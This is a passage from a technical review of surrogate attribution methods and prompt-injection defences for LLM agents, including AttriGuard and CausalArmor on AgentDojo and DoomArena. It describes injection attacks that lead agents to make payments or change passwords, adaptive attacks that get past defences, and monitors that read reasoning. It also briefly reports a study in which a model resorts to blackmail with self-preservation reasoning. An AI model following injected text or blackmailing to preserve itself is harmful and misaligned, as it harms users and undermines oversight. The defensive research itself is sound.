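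Prompts tuned for one model didn't help the others either, and lowered their accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on average. So a surrogate seems a poor way to predict how a closed model will respond to reworded instructions, even if the same company made both.

### Attention as a guide

Developers who run an open model can also read its attention weights, which determine how much the computation at one token draws on each earlier token. A single run supplies these weights for the whole input, which makes them a tempting substitute for leave-one-out scores. They are also very similar across models. Chlenski and colleagues added up the attention that each sentence received from the position where the answer begins, and averaged it over all parts of the network. The median squared correlation between two open models' results was 0.904. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose answers and scores didn't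 match those of any other model, had attention patterns like those of the larger Qwen models.

Despite this, attention was almost useless for predicting whether a sentence pushed another model towards an answer or away from it. Its squared correlation with leave-one-out scores was 0.002 or 0.003, depending on how the researchers combined the weights. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a push towards an answer from a push away. Suppose three sentences have leave-one-out scores of 3, −3 and 0, and receive 40%, 40% and 20% of the attention. The two sentences that mattered receive the most attention, but the correlation between attention and the scores is zero, and it rises to 1 if the minus sign is dropped.

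This pattern is weaker in the real data. When the researchers ignored the sign of the scores, average attention explained about 20% of the variance. Part of that came from the question, which receives the most attention and has the largest effect. For passage sentences, average attention explained 14% of the variance, or 11% after correcting for sentence length.

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, offer an explanation for the similarity. They measured the total attention each token of a document receives in 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. On average, a model's ranking of the tokens correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models for the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus for a different one. The ranking therefore depends much more on the text than on the model.

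They then compared attention with each token's overall influence, meaning how strongly the model's outputs respond to a small change in that token. For a small Qwen model, the average rank correlation was 0.635. In a simplified network with one layer, a token's influence through each part of the network is proportional to its attention weight, which explains why the two are correlated. Unlike a leave-one-out score, which has a sign and concerns one decision, this influence measures only size and covers the model's outputs at every later position. Two models can therefore agree closely on which words are influential and still disagree on whether a particular sentence favours "true".

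Maiorca and colleagues also found similar patterns of influence in models without an attention mechanism, which is further evidence that the patterns come from the text.

A better internal guide is how much deleting a sentence changes the final representation. On passage sentences, this explained 42.5% of the variance in the size of another model's scores, or 39.8% after the correction for length. But it also doesn't give the sign of a score, and it requires one run per sentence. A developer who has made those runs can get the signed score directly from the log-odds.

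### When the surrogate names the right sentence

A case study in the revision suggests that the average of 0.404 comes from a surrogate that is good on some inputs and useless on others, rather than mediocre on all of them. The revision also offers a way to tell these inputs apart using only the surrogate.

The method uses the surrogate's own answer and its leave-one-out score for each sentence of the passage. If the surrogate answers "false", the method reverses the signs of the scores, so that a positive score always means the sentence supported the answer. The surrogate's support on that prompt is the highest of these scores. For example, if a surrogate answers "true", its support is 5.2 when the sentences score 5.2, 0.3 and −0.4, but only 0.6 when they score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, because no single sentence strongly supports the answer.

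Chlenski and colleagues ranked the BoolQ prompts by the support of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and split off the top third. They then checked how often the same sentence had the largest effect in both Qwen and GPT-4o.

| Method | Names GPT-4o's top sentence |
|---|---|
| Qwen, top third by support | 82% |
| Qwen, remaining two thirds | 47% |
| Word overlap with the question, top third | 63% |
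| Chance, top third | 29% |

The squared correlation between the two models' scores on passage sentences was 0.57 in the top third and 0.14 in the rest. In the top ninth, it was 0.68, and the two models had the same top sentence 93% of the time.

Word overlap, which uses no model and just picks the sentence that shares the most content words with the question, is a demanding baseline. It reaches 63%, so many of these prompts are easy, and the surrogate's real advantage is about 19 percentage points. The surrogate also gives each sentence a graded score. After the researchers removed differences between prompts, the size of Qwen's scores explained 61% of the variance in the size of GPT-4o's, compared with 26% for the number of shared words.

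The result held for the other hosted models. Across all six, Qwen identified the top sentence in 76% to 86% of the prompts with high support and 43% to 53% of the other prompts. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model did nearly as well, at 70% to 84% and 42% to 48%, respectively. When both surrogates had high support for a prompt, they identified the same sentence 90% of the time.

Two hosted models also agreed with each other about as often as Qwen agreed with either of them, 78% of the time on the third of inputs where Qwen's support was highest and 49% on the rest. So high support seems to identify inputs on which most competent models rely on the same sentence, rather than a particular resemblance between Qwen and GPT-4o. On the other two thirds, a stronger surrogate might not do much better.

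### Confidence, absent evidence and unshared errors

Chlenski and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which is to trust a surrogate whenever it is confident. They ranked the same prompts by how far the log-odds were from zero. The table gives the share of prompts on which the surrogate and target had the same top sentence, as a median over the six hosted targets.

| Prompts ranked by | Qwen: top third | Qwen: rest | Llama: top third | Llama: rest |
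|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's support | 82% | 49% | 81% | 44% |
| Surrogate's confidence | 57% | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Target's confidence | 66% | 58% | 63% | 55% |

The surrogate's confidence did not help for any of the twelve surrogate-target pairs. The target's confidence helped slightly, but a developer can use it only if the API returns log-probabilities. Confidence and support differ because a model can assign a high probability to an answer that no single sentence supports. The model may have learned the answer in training, or the passage may give the evidence twice, so each copy scores low.

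The method works much less well when an answer depends on something the passage doesn't mention. The surrogate answered "true" to more than four fifths of the prompts with high support. Among Qwen's "true" answers, the top sentence matched in 80% to 90% of the high-support prompts and 40% to 56% of the others. Among its "false" answers, the top sentence matched in 53% to 68% of the high-support prompts and 44% to 52% of the others. One sentence usually supports a true statement, but deleting sentences can't reveal evidence that is absent. An agent can also base a decision on absent evidence, for instance when it refuses a refund because the customer supplied no receipt.

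The surrogate also fails to explain errors that it doesn't share. When a hosted model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same one, their top sentences matched in 66% to 80% of the high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly, the match rate fell to 40% to 49%, no better than on the low-support prompts. In a true/false task, the developer can see that the answers differ, and the agreement check proposed by Liu, Yu and colleagues would send such a prompt to the target. But the errors that Qwen doesn't share are the most important cases for someone investigating why a closed model went wrong.

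The top third is defined by a ranking, so a developer needs a collection of similar inputs before calling any one of them high or low. All of these results come from BoolQ, whose passages are short enough that a random guess is right 29% of the time, while an agent's history may have dozens of spans.

### The same scale for both studies

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel reported a correlation of r = 0.94 for AttriBoT, and Chlenski and colleagues reported a median r² of 0.404 for open-to-closed pairs. An r² of 0.404 corresponds to an r of about 0.64, so a large gap remains when both results are expressed as r.

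| Comparison | r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with itself on a repeat run, BoolQ | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| AttriBoT, Llama 8B and Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| AttriBoT, Llama 1B and Llama 70B, HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B, BoolQ passages, high support | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Median open-to-closed pair, BoolQ sentences | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Llama 8B and Llama 70B, BoolQ passages, other prompts | 0.40 | 0.16 |
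| Median open-to-closed pair, BoolQ words | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Both studies compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B, but the squared correlation was 0.88 in one and 0.57 or 0.16 in the other. Since the models were the same, the gap must come from the task and the way of measuring.

In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's test, the answer is usually a name or phrase that appears in the supporting text. Almost any model will give that answer a very low probability without the sentence that contains it, so the probability falls sharply for both models. A true/false answer has only one alternative, and its probability may stay high for other reasons after the sentence is removed. The researchers also dropped SQuAD questions that the text couldn't answer, which removed some of the cases where evidence is absent. This affects their SQuAD results, but not the correlations in the table.

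Input length also affects the correlation. A HotpotQA input has about 41 sentences, most of which are irrelevant and score near zero in both models, so one or two large scores can produce a high correlation on their own. The average BoolQ prompt yields only eight deletions, and several of those remove instructions or the question.

The studies also used different measures of a sentence's effect. AttriBoT measures the fall in log-probability, which stays close to zero while a model remains nearly certain. Two confident models can therefore have similar scores for a sentence that changes their log-odds by very different amounts.

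Neither study varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is unknown. The gap is smaller on BoolQ's high-support prompts, which are the most like HotpotQA in that one sentence contains the answer. An agent that copies an account number from an email is probably closer to AttriBoT's conditions, while one that weighs several documents before approving a request is closer to the lower rows of the table.

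### Newer targets

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are all well behind the leading models of late 2026. Researchers can't simply repeat the study on the newest models, because many of them don't return log-probabilities. Measuring attribution fidelity requires the target model's own scores, and a developer who can get those scores has less need for a surrogate.

The existing data give only weak evidence of how well surrogates would match current models. On the prompts with high support, Qwen named GPT-4.1's top sentence 76% of the time and Llama 70%, the lowest rate for each surrogate among the hosted models. If surrogates match stronger and more confident models less well, the figures for current models would be lower. But GPT-4.1 also had the most missing values, and one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

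In their work on agents, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues use newer surrogates, including a Qwen3.5 model with two billion parameters and SmolLM3 with three billion. Their closed target is still GPT-4.1, and they measure success against annotated sources. Leave-one-out scoring with SmolLM3 ranked the annotated source first for 34% of questions, between the results for the Qwen and Granite models. Newer surrogates are easy to obtain, but without log-probabilities from newer closed targets, a developer has to test a surrogate's ranking another way, such as by changing the input and observing how the target's output changes.

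## Testing the target directly by replay and resampling

A developer who gets only text from a closed model can still estimate how likely a decision was by running the model many times on the same input and counting how often it makes that decision. The developer can then remove one span and repeat the runs. The difference between the two rates measures the span's effect on the target itself, so it doesn't matter whether any surrogate resembles the target, but the drawback is that this takes many runs.

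### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an agent makes a certain payment in 90% of runs with an email in its input and in 60% of runs without it. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives n, the number of runs to make on each side:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates with and without the span. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting a difference where there is none) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real one).

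| Rate with the span | Rate without it | Runs on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 29 |
| 10% | 5% | 432 |
| 99.97% | 98.2% | about 450 |

In the last row, the span raises the log-odds from 4 to 8. A surrogate can measure an effect of that size in two runs, but counting barely detects it because the decision happens almost every time with or without the span.

Very large effects can be detected with few runs. If the agent pays in all four runs with the email and in none of the four without it, the difference is significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.03). Injected instructions can have effects this large, because a user's request alone would seldom lead an agent to pay a stranger.

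The runs should use the agent's normal settings. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs are identical apart from small variations in hosted models. The counts then show only whether the most likely output has changed.

Testing every span this way takes many runs. With 40 spans and a 5% significance level, about two spans would appear to matter by chance alone. The standard correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which raises the number of runs in the payment example to 61 for each of 41 inputs, or 2,501 in total. If the developer first uses a surrogate to pick out three spans and tests only those on the target, the target needs only 39 runs for each of four inputs, or 156 in total. Spans that the surrogate ranks too low are never tested individually, but the developer can add one more set of runs with all three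 spans removed. If the decision still happens as often, the surrogate has missed its cause.

### Outputs that can't be counted

Counting works when a program can recognise the decision, such as a payment to a particular account. A summary or a piece of advice may be worded differently in every run. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole sets of outputs. Their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis, replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning and samples several outputs from the original prompt and several from the altered one. It converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the energy distance between the two sets:

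E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original output and an altered one, B between two original outputs, and C between two altered ones. If outputs from the same prompt are on average 0.10 apart and outputs from different prompts are 0.25 apart, E is 0.30. If the word had no effect, A would also be about 0.10 and E would be close to zero.

The method repeats this for several neighbours of each word and averages the distances and their p-values. An averaged p-value can be too small by up to a factor of two, so borderline results aren't reliable. Replacing a word avoids the broken sentence that deleting it would leave, but a low score may only mean that the replacement was close in meaning to the original.

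Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven models. GPT-4's ranking correlated between −0.07 and 0.04 with those of five small open models, and only 0.14 with that of GPT-3.5. Noise may explain much of this weak agreement, which would otherwise count against surrogates. In the paper's clinical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect, and a ranking of words that barely matter will be unstable. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also fluctuated when the researchers took few samples.

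For their text-only method, MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried five ways of measuring how close a new output is to the original one:

- the similarity of the two outputs' embeddings
- BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match the individual tokens of the two texts
- BARTScore, the probability that an auxiliary language model would write the original output if given the new one
- a version of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model
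- the log-odds, according to a model trained to judge such questions, that the new output follows from the original.

For a small summarisation model, the researchers compared the resulting scores with those from the model's own log-probabilities. The rank correlation was 0.58 for embedding similarity and BERTScore, and 0.43 for BARTScore. For a second model that answered questions about a text, the correlations for all five measures were between 0.44 and 0.47. Scores based on text alone only partly reproduce the ranking from log-probabilities.

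Text-based leave-one-out still tends to be a better guide than asking the model which parts mattered. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 summarise news articles and rank the parts that mattered most to each summary. They then deleted the top-ranked parts under each method and measured how much the summary changed. On one dataset, the leave-one-out ranking scored 12.3 and DeepSeek-V3's own ranking scored 10.5. On another, both scored 13.5.

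Embedding similarity is a poor measure for tool calls, because changing one digit of an account number hardly affects the embedding. For a payment, the developer should check whether the account number and amount match exactly.

### Re-running an agent with weakened instructions

AttriGuard, a defence from March 2026, applies a replay test while the agent is working. It rewrites outside text to keep the facts but no longer read as an instruction, then checks whether the agent still makes the same tool call. It doesn't delete the tool results, because legitimate calls depend on them too.

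AttriGuard defines the influence of outside text on an agent's tool call as the drop in the call's log-probability when the text is weakened so that it can no longer direct the agent. This is a leave-one-out score, except that the text is weakened rather than removed. Closed models don't expose these log-probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a cruder test and checks whether the call appears again in one new run.

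AttriGuard uses a separate language model to rewrite the text at one of three levels. The first level turns structured data into ordinary sentences, because agents are particularly sensitive to text that looks like a tool call. The second also turns commands into descriptions, so an order to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report. The third also removes claims that one action is necessary for another. The second level is the default.

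The agent then proposes its next calls from a history in which only the tool results have changed. AttriGuard keeps the agent's earlier messages and calls as they were because small, harmless differences would otherwise build up over a long task. A call passes if the new run includes a call to the same function with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks a call that fails and gives the agent an empty result with a warning.

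The developers tested AttriGuard mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work with banking, travel, office and workplace chat software. They used 92 user tasks and 882 attacks, after excluding cases where the user had told the agent to follow outside content. The table gives results for two of the four models they tested, with attack success rates averaged over four standard attacks.

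| | Gemini 2.5 Flash: undefended | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B: undefended | Llama 3.3 70B: AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 16.9% | 0% | 15.5% | 0% |
| Tasks completed when not attacked | 57.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Average time per attacked task | 11.5 s | 32.4 s | 14.2 s | 41.2 s |

With GPT-4.1 mini, the attack success rate was 12.2% at the first level of rewriting and 0% at the second.

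In a harder test, an automated attacker that knew how the defence worked could revise its text up to 200 times per case. It succeeded against AttriGuard's third level in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. The same attacker succeeded in 50 of 61 cases with Gemini against MELON, a defence that re-runs the agent with the user's request masked.

The attacks that beat AttriGuard all tried to make the agent visit a particular website. The text only had to mention that more information was available there, so the rewriting had no command to weaken. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this gap more directly. The user has authorised either of two packages, and a claim planted in outside text changes which one the agent picks. The rewriting leaves the claim in place because it is a statement, not a command, so the agent still makes the same call.

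A single new run is also a noisy test. If a legitimate call reappears 98% of the time, a task with 18 calls has about a 30% chance of at least one wrong block. Tasks in AgentDojo's travel section can take up to 18 calls, and the number of tasks Llama completed fell most there, by roughly 20%. An independent audit by Ahad and colleagues was less favourable overall. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of matched unauthorised ones, a difference that may be due to chance.

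### When an agent settles on following an injection

AttriGuard's new run includes any reasoning the agent writes before its next call. A surrogate that scores a recorded call may instead have the original reasoning in its input, which matters if the agent chooses the call during that reasoning.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured when that happens in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed AgentDojo episodes up to the step where the injected text first appears in the agent's input, then repeatedly ran the agent from there to the end. They did eight runs from each starting point when the agent did no thinking (written reasoning before each action) and four when it did, except for Gemini, which had four in both cases.

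If every branch from a starting point ends the same way, the outcome was already fixed when the agent read the injection. If the branches end differently, it depended on something later. The read-time share, V, measures this across all the starting points:

V = variance of the compliance rate between starting points / total variance of the outcomes

For example, suppose the agent follows the injection in 90% of branches from half of the starting points and in 10% from the other half. The variance between starting points is 0.16 and the total variance is 0.25, so V is 0.64.

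| Agent and tasks | V without thinking | V with thinking | Attack success without thinking | Attack success with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four sections | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and chat | 0.52 | 0.39 | 62% | 80% |
| SmolLM3-3B, banking and chat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |

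For Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in V is 0.22 to 0.38. The drops for Qwen3-14B and Gemini are less certain because their intervals include zero. Thinking made the Qwen models safer and the Nemotron and Gemini models easier to attack.

Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the change. On banking tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote about the same amount of reasoning under three kinds of attack, but V fell by 0.25 when the injection was disguised as a message from the user and by only 0.06 when it was a command to ignore previous instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that the fake user message gives the agent two apparently legitimate requests to weigh, though they haven't tested this explanation causally.

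To see how the outcome developed, the researchers cut the reasoning at three points and had the agent continue four times from each cut. They did this only for starting points whose branches had ended differently. For Qwen3-8B on banking tasks, combining these results with the read-time share shows how much of the variance was already determined at each stage.

| Stage | Share of outcome variance settled |
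|---|---|
| Injection read, no reasoning yet | 0.66 |
| 30% of the reasoning written | 0.78 |
| 50% written | 0.84 |
| 70% written | 0.87 |

The outcome becomes fixed gradually, though not always evenly. For Qwen3-14B, the settled share of the remaining variance was 0.30 at the first cut, 0.32 at the second and 0.66 at the third. These estimates are coarse because each setting had only 32 to 39 starting points. All the starting points came from episodes in which Qwen3-8B ran with thinking disabled, so the other models were continuing a history they hadn't written.

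The reasoning may also give no sign of the action that follows. In one banking case, the injection asked the agent to change the account password. Halfway through, the agent had not mentioned a password or the injected text, and had written that the user's message was unclear. The original run and all four continuations then changed the password.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* that answers often settle well before the reasoning ends. They stopped Qwen3 models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the reasoning in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool from a fixed set, the choice almost never changed.

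The two results are compatible. The tool-selection tasks tested an ordinary choice of tool, with no attacker's request competing with the user's. A forced answer also shows what the model would do if it stopped reasoning immediately, whereas Jia and colleagues let it continue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also elicits actions partway through the reasoning, and defines the moment of commitment as the point after which the elicited action stays the same. Every decision has such a moment under that definition, even one that was still changing just before the end.

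### What a score at the final tool call misses

An agent's reasoning usually settles most of the outcome before the agent writes its tool call. If that reasoning stays in the surrogate's input, the email that led to a payment can score close to zero, as in the earlier example. A replay that starts before the reasoning measures the email's whole effect.

If the surrogate's input leaves out the reasoning, the score describes an agent that acts without thinking. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's compliance rate at each starting point with and without thinking and found a correlation of only 0.61, compared with 0.98 when they changed only the sampling settings. Thinking therefore changes which inputs are dangerous, so a surrogate that skips the reasoning could misjudge them even if it were an exact copy of the target.

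Scoring the reasoning and the call together, as Kim and colleagues do, captures influence that passes through the reasoning, but only along the one path the agent happened to take. The probability of the call is a sum over every piece of reasoning, r, that the agent might have written:

P(call | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(call | x, r)

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The agent reads a calendar entry about the plumber's visit on Tuesday, mentions the visit in its reasoning, and pays. Without the calendar entry, the sentence about Tuesday becomes very unlikely, so the entry gets a high score. But the agent would have paid anyway and given other reasons. Repeated runs with and without the entry would show that it made no difference, because they count every payment, whatever reasons the agent gives.

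*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for sampling many continuations instead of studying one piece of reasoning. The paper found that in scenarios where a model resorts to blackmail, its sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on the decision, and that the effects of hand-edited reasoning were small and unstable compared with those of resampling. Deleting a step may achieve little because the model can write it again. This is a problem for any defence that masks reasoning but leaves its source in the input.

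Continuing from partial reasoning can also catch an attack before the model makes the tool call. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the tool calls from four continuations, without telling it what the injection was. They measured how often the resulting score was higher for a run that followed the injection than for a run from the same starting point that didn't. Chance is 0.5. On banking tasks, with 30% of the reasoning written, this method scored 0.76, and they estimated that no monitor reading the same text could exceed about 0.78. GPT-4o scored 0.50 when it read the reasoning directly.

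This kind of test requires an interface that shows the model's reasoning and lets the developer restart the model partway through it. Many closed models offer neither feature, so the developer has to re-run the whole step, and a single re-run is weak evidence. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, two runs with thinking from the same starting point agreed in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. A majority vote needed up to 11 runs per task for Qwen3-8B and up to 17 for Nemotron to identify the more likely outcome with 90% probability. That many runs is practical when investigating an incident afterward, but a live agent would need all of them before each payment it checked.

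## Trials in agent defences

*AttriGuard* (2026) re-runs the target to check a tool call, while CausalArmor re-runs it only when a surrogate's scores look suspicious. Kim and colleagues at Google and Seoul National University released CausalArmor as a preprint in February 2026 and presented it in July at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The conference abstract is the same as the preprint's, and the figures below come from the preprint.

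CausalArmor uses surrogate scores to decide when to clean an agent's input and which parts to clean. Kim and colleagues designed it as an alternative to defences that check or clean everything the agent reads. Those defences can stop most attacks, but they slow the agent down and remove information it needs, even though most conversations contain no attack.

### How CausalArmor handles a tool call

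The software intercepts each tool call that the agent proposes and works through these steps:

1. If the action isn't privileged, or the agent has read no outside material, the software runs the call immediately.
2. Otherwise, the surrogate (a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters) computes leave-one-out scores for the user's request and for each tool result.
3. The software flags every tool result that outscores the user's request. If there are none, it runs the call.
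4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites each flagged result. It sees the user's request and the definition of the tool the agent was about to use, and its prompt tells it to remove any instructions and keep the facts that are relevant to the request.
5. The software replaces the agent's written reasoning after the first flagged result with a placeholder.
6. The agent chooses again from the cleaned history, and the software runs the new call.

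In the earlier payment example, the software would flag the email. Gemini would remove the line asking for £500 and leave the rest for the agent to deal with. The agent would then have no reason to pay anyone.

The algorithm doesn't score the agent's second choice, so if the rewritten email still contains the instruction and the agent follows it again, the payment goes through.

Raising the margin, τ, makes the software flag more tool results, and a very high τ makes it clean all of them. Suppose the user's request scores 0.30 per token and three tool results score 0.35, 0.25 and 0.02. At τ = 0, the software flags only the first. At τ = 0.1 it also flags the second, and at τ = 0.3 it flags all three.

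In the trials, τ = 0 was enough to bring attack success close to zero. Kim and colleagues note that security and usefulness need not change steadily with τ, because each extra rewrite may remove either an injected instruction or a fact that would have led the agent to the right action.

### Results on AgentDojo

Kim and colleagues ran all four sections of AgentDojo with three agents, using three attack templates. One was the benchmark's standard template, which newer models may have seen in training. For this reason, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write the other two after showing it cases where the standard one had failed.

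The table compares CausalArmor with an undefended agent and with PromptArmor, which has a language model clean every tool result. Attack success is averaged over the three templates, and running times are relative to the undefended agent's.

| Agent and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Running time, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 53.6% | 1.00 | 17.2% |
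| Gemini 2.5 Flash, PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, none | 89.4% | 1.00 | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, none | 92.8% | 1.00 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

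PromptArmor uses no scores but is about as secure as CausalArmor, so the main benefit of the scores is that the agent can skip much of the cleaning. Agents completed 8 to 15 percentage points more tasks with CausalArmor than with PromptArmor, and they took much less time.

The preprint describes utility as close to that of an undefended agent, which slightly overstates it for the two stronger agents. Gemini 3 Pro's figures correspond to 84 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks with the defence and 90 without it, and Claude's completion rate fell by 7 points. With so few tasks, some of the drop may be due to chance. If the loss is real, the rewriting is more likely to have caused it than the masking of the agent's reasoning, because masking slightly raised the completion rate on average.

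Under the standard attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash also completed more of the user's own tasks with CausalArmor (50.9%) than without it (32.5%).

The running times suggest that the software also intervened when there was no attack. According to the conference slides, *Causal Armor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), scoring makes one agent call take about 10% longer. But the agents took 22% to 30% longer on ordinary tasks. Rewriting and second attempts probably account for most of the difference.

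An outside reconstruction supports this. Ahad and colleagues found no released code for CausalArmor, so they rebuilt it from the published description, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and the same Gemma surrogate. On 26 privileged decisions without an attack, their version intervened in 18 and rewrote 53 of the 96 tool results. Rewriting took about 2.4 seconds per intervention, but it doesn't necessarily make the task fail, because the agent can often make the same call from the rewritten text.

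Attacks succeeded more often in Ahad and colleagues' reconstruction than in the original trials. They succeeded in 3.4% of 949 runs and in 5.1% of a second set of 629, while Kim and colleagues reported 0.4% to 0.6% for the same agent. Ahad and colleagues don't present their version as an exact copy, so differences in the code or the attacks may explain the gap. The agent completed 51.5% of ordinary tasks in the reconstruction, compared with 56.3% in the original.

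### Results on DoomArena

DoomArena is a harder test because the attacker is a language model. It reads the conversation between the agent and a simulated customer, and can alter the shop's product catalogue in response. Kim and colleagues ran 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, using five random seeds.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Running time, no attack | Attack success rate |
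|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.57% | 1.00 | 88.87% |
| Repeating the user's request | 65.04% | 1.06 | 72.70% |
| PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections | 55.13% | 1.16 | 5.57% |
| CausalArmor | 70.96% | 1.38 | 3.65% |

In a run of 115 tasks, these rates amount to about 102 successful attacks without a defence and four with CausalArmor. An appendix to the preprint gives the undefended rate as 89.47%, a practically insignificant difference. PIGuard was nearly as secure as CausalArmor, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks with it.

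The table doesn't include the share of users' tasks completed under attack. The attacker can delete information the agent needs, so that share would be close to zero with any defence. CausalArmor can stop the agent from doing what the attacker wants, but it can't restore the deleted information.

The attacker in DoomArena adapts to the conversation. A stronger test would use an attacker who adapts to the defence and can try messages against the surrogate until one gets a low score.

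### Masking the agent's reasoning

Rewriting a tool result doesn't remove what the agent has already written about it. If the agent wrote earlier that it had to make a transfer, it will reread that note when it makes its second choice, and may propose the transfer again even though the instruction is gone. Step 5 removes such notes but keeps the agent's earlier tool calls and their results, so the agent still has a record of what it has done.

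Kim and colleagues measured the effect of masking by turning it off. Averaged over all agents and attacks, the attack success rate was 1.75% without masking and 0.29% with it. The undefended average on AgentDojo was about 11%, so rewriting stops most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and masking stops about five sixths of the rest. Agents completed 75.11% of ordinary tasks with masking and 74.61% without it, a negligible difference.

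The slides list masking as optional. Masking makes an agent's behaviour harder to debug, which is one reason to leave it out. A developer can avoid most of that problem by saving the original reasoning in a log that the agent doesn't read.

### Surrogate size and family

Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of surrogate matters by keeping Gemini 3 Pro as the agent and trying surrogates of different sizes from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Ministral families. Surrogates with more than eight billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. The slides describe the gains beyond eight billion as marginal, so a model of that size seems a reasonable starting point for a developer with limited hardware, although the main trials used one with 12 billion.

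Gemma gave the best balance of speed and security. Kim and colleagues link this to its similarity to Gemini, since Google makes both. Chlenski and colleagues also found slightly better agreement between models from the same family, but Gemma may be better at this task whatever the agent. The Gemma surrogate also worked with Claude Sonnet 4, so a shared family isn't essential.

### What a low attack success rate shows

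These trials are good evidence that the whole pipeline works against the attacks tested. They don't show that the surrogate's scores equal the target's, because Kim and colleagues couldn't compute the target's scores for closed agents. In the slides, they call the match between a surrogate's scores and a larger model's the "remaining open question".

A surrogate can support a good defence even if its scores are far from the target's, because at τ = 0 the decision depends only on which score is higher. Suppose the email scores 0.5 per token and the user's request 0.025 on the surrogate, while the target's own scores would be 0.2 and 0.15. The software flags the email in both cases, although the email's lead is 0.475 on the surrogate and only 0.05 on the target. A surrogate that flagged every tool result would also give a low attack success rate, because the software would then clean them all.

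The attack success rate also depends on how often the agent would follow the injection without a defence. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, also tests five undefended agents on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Their attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 58.6% for GPT-4o mini. A rate of 0.3% with a defence would therefore be a large improvement for GPT-4o mini, but it would be no evidence that the defence helped Claude Haiku 4.5.

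For the same reason, the DoomArena result is better evidence of how well the defence works than the AgentDojo results for strong agents. Suppose a defence lets through one in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Gemini 3 Pro's average attack success rate on AgentDojo would fall from 6.5% to 0.65%, which looks excellent, but its rate on DoomArena would fall from about 89% to only 8.9%. The observed DoomArena rate was 3.65%, so about one in 24 such attacks got through.

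A more direct test would use a large open model as the agent. The researchers could then compute its exact scores for each privileged action and count how often its scores and the surrogate's flag the same tool results. This would separate errors in the surrogate's scores from failures of the rewriting.

### The bound on attack probability

Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the probability that an attack succeeds at some point in a task:

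P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × e^−(β + γ)

T is the number of steps in the task, and M is the number of malicious privileged actions open to the agent. The other two quantities are differences in log-probability:

- β is the agent's own preference for the right action. With the rewritten tool results removed altogether, the right action is ahead of every malicious one by at least β.
- γ is the contribution of the rewriting. The rewritten text supports the right action more than any malicious one, by at least γ.

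With the rewritten text, the right action's log-probability exceeds that of each malicious action by at least β + γ. The right action's probability can't exceed 1, so each malicious action has a probability of at most e^−(β + γ). Summing this bound over M actions and T steps gives the limit.

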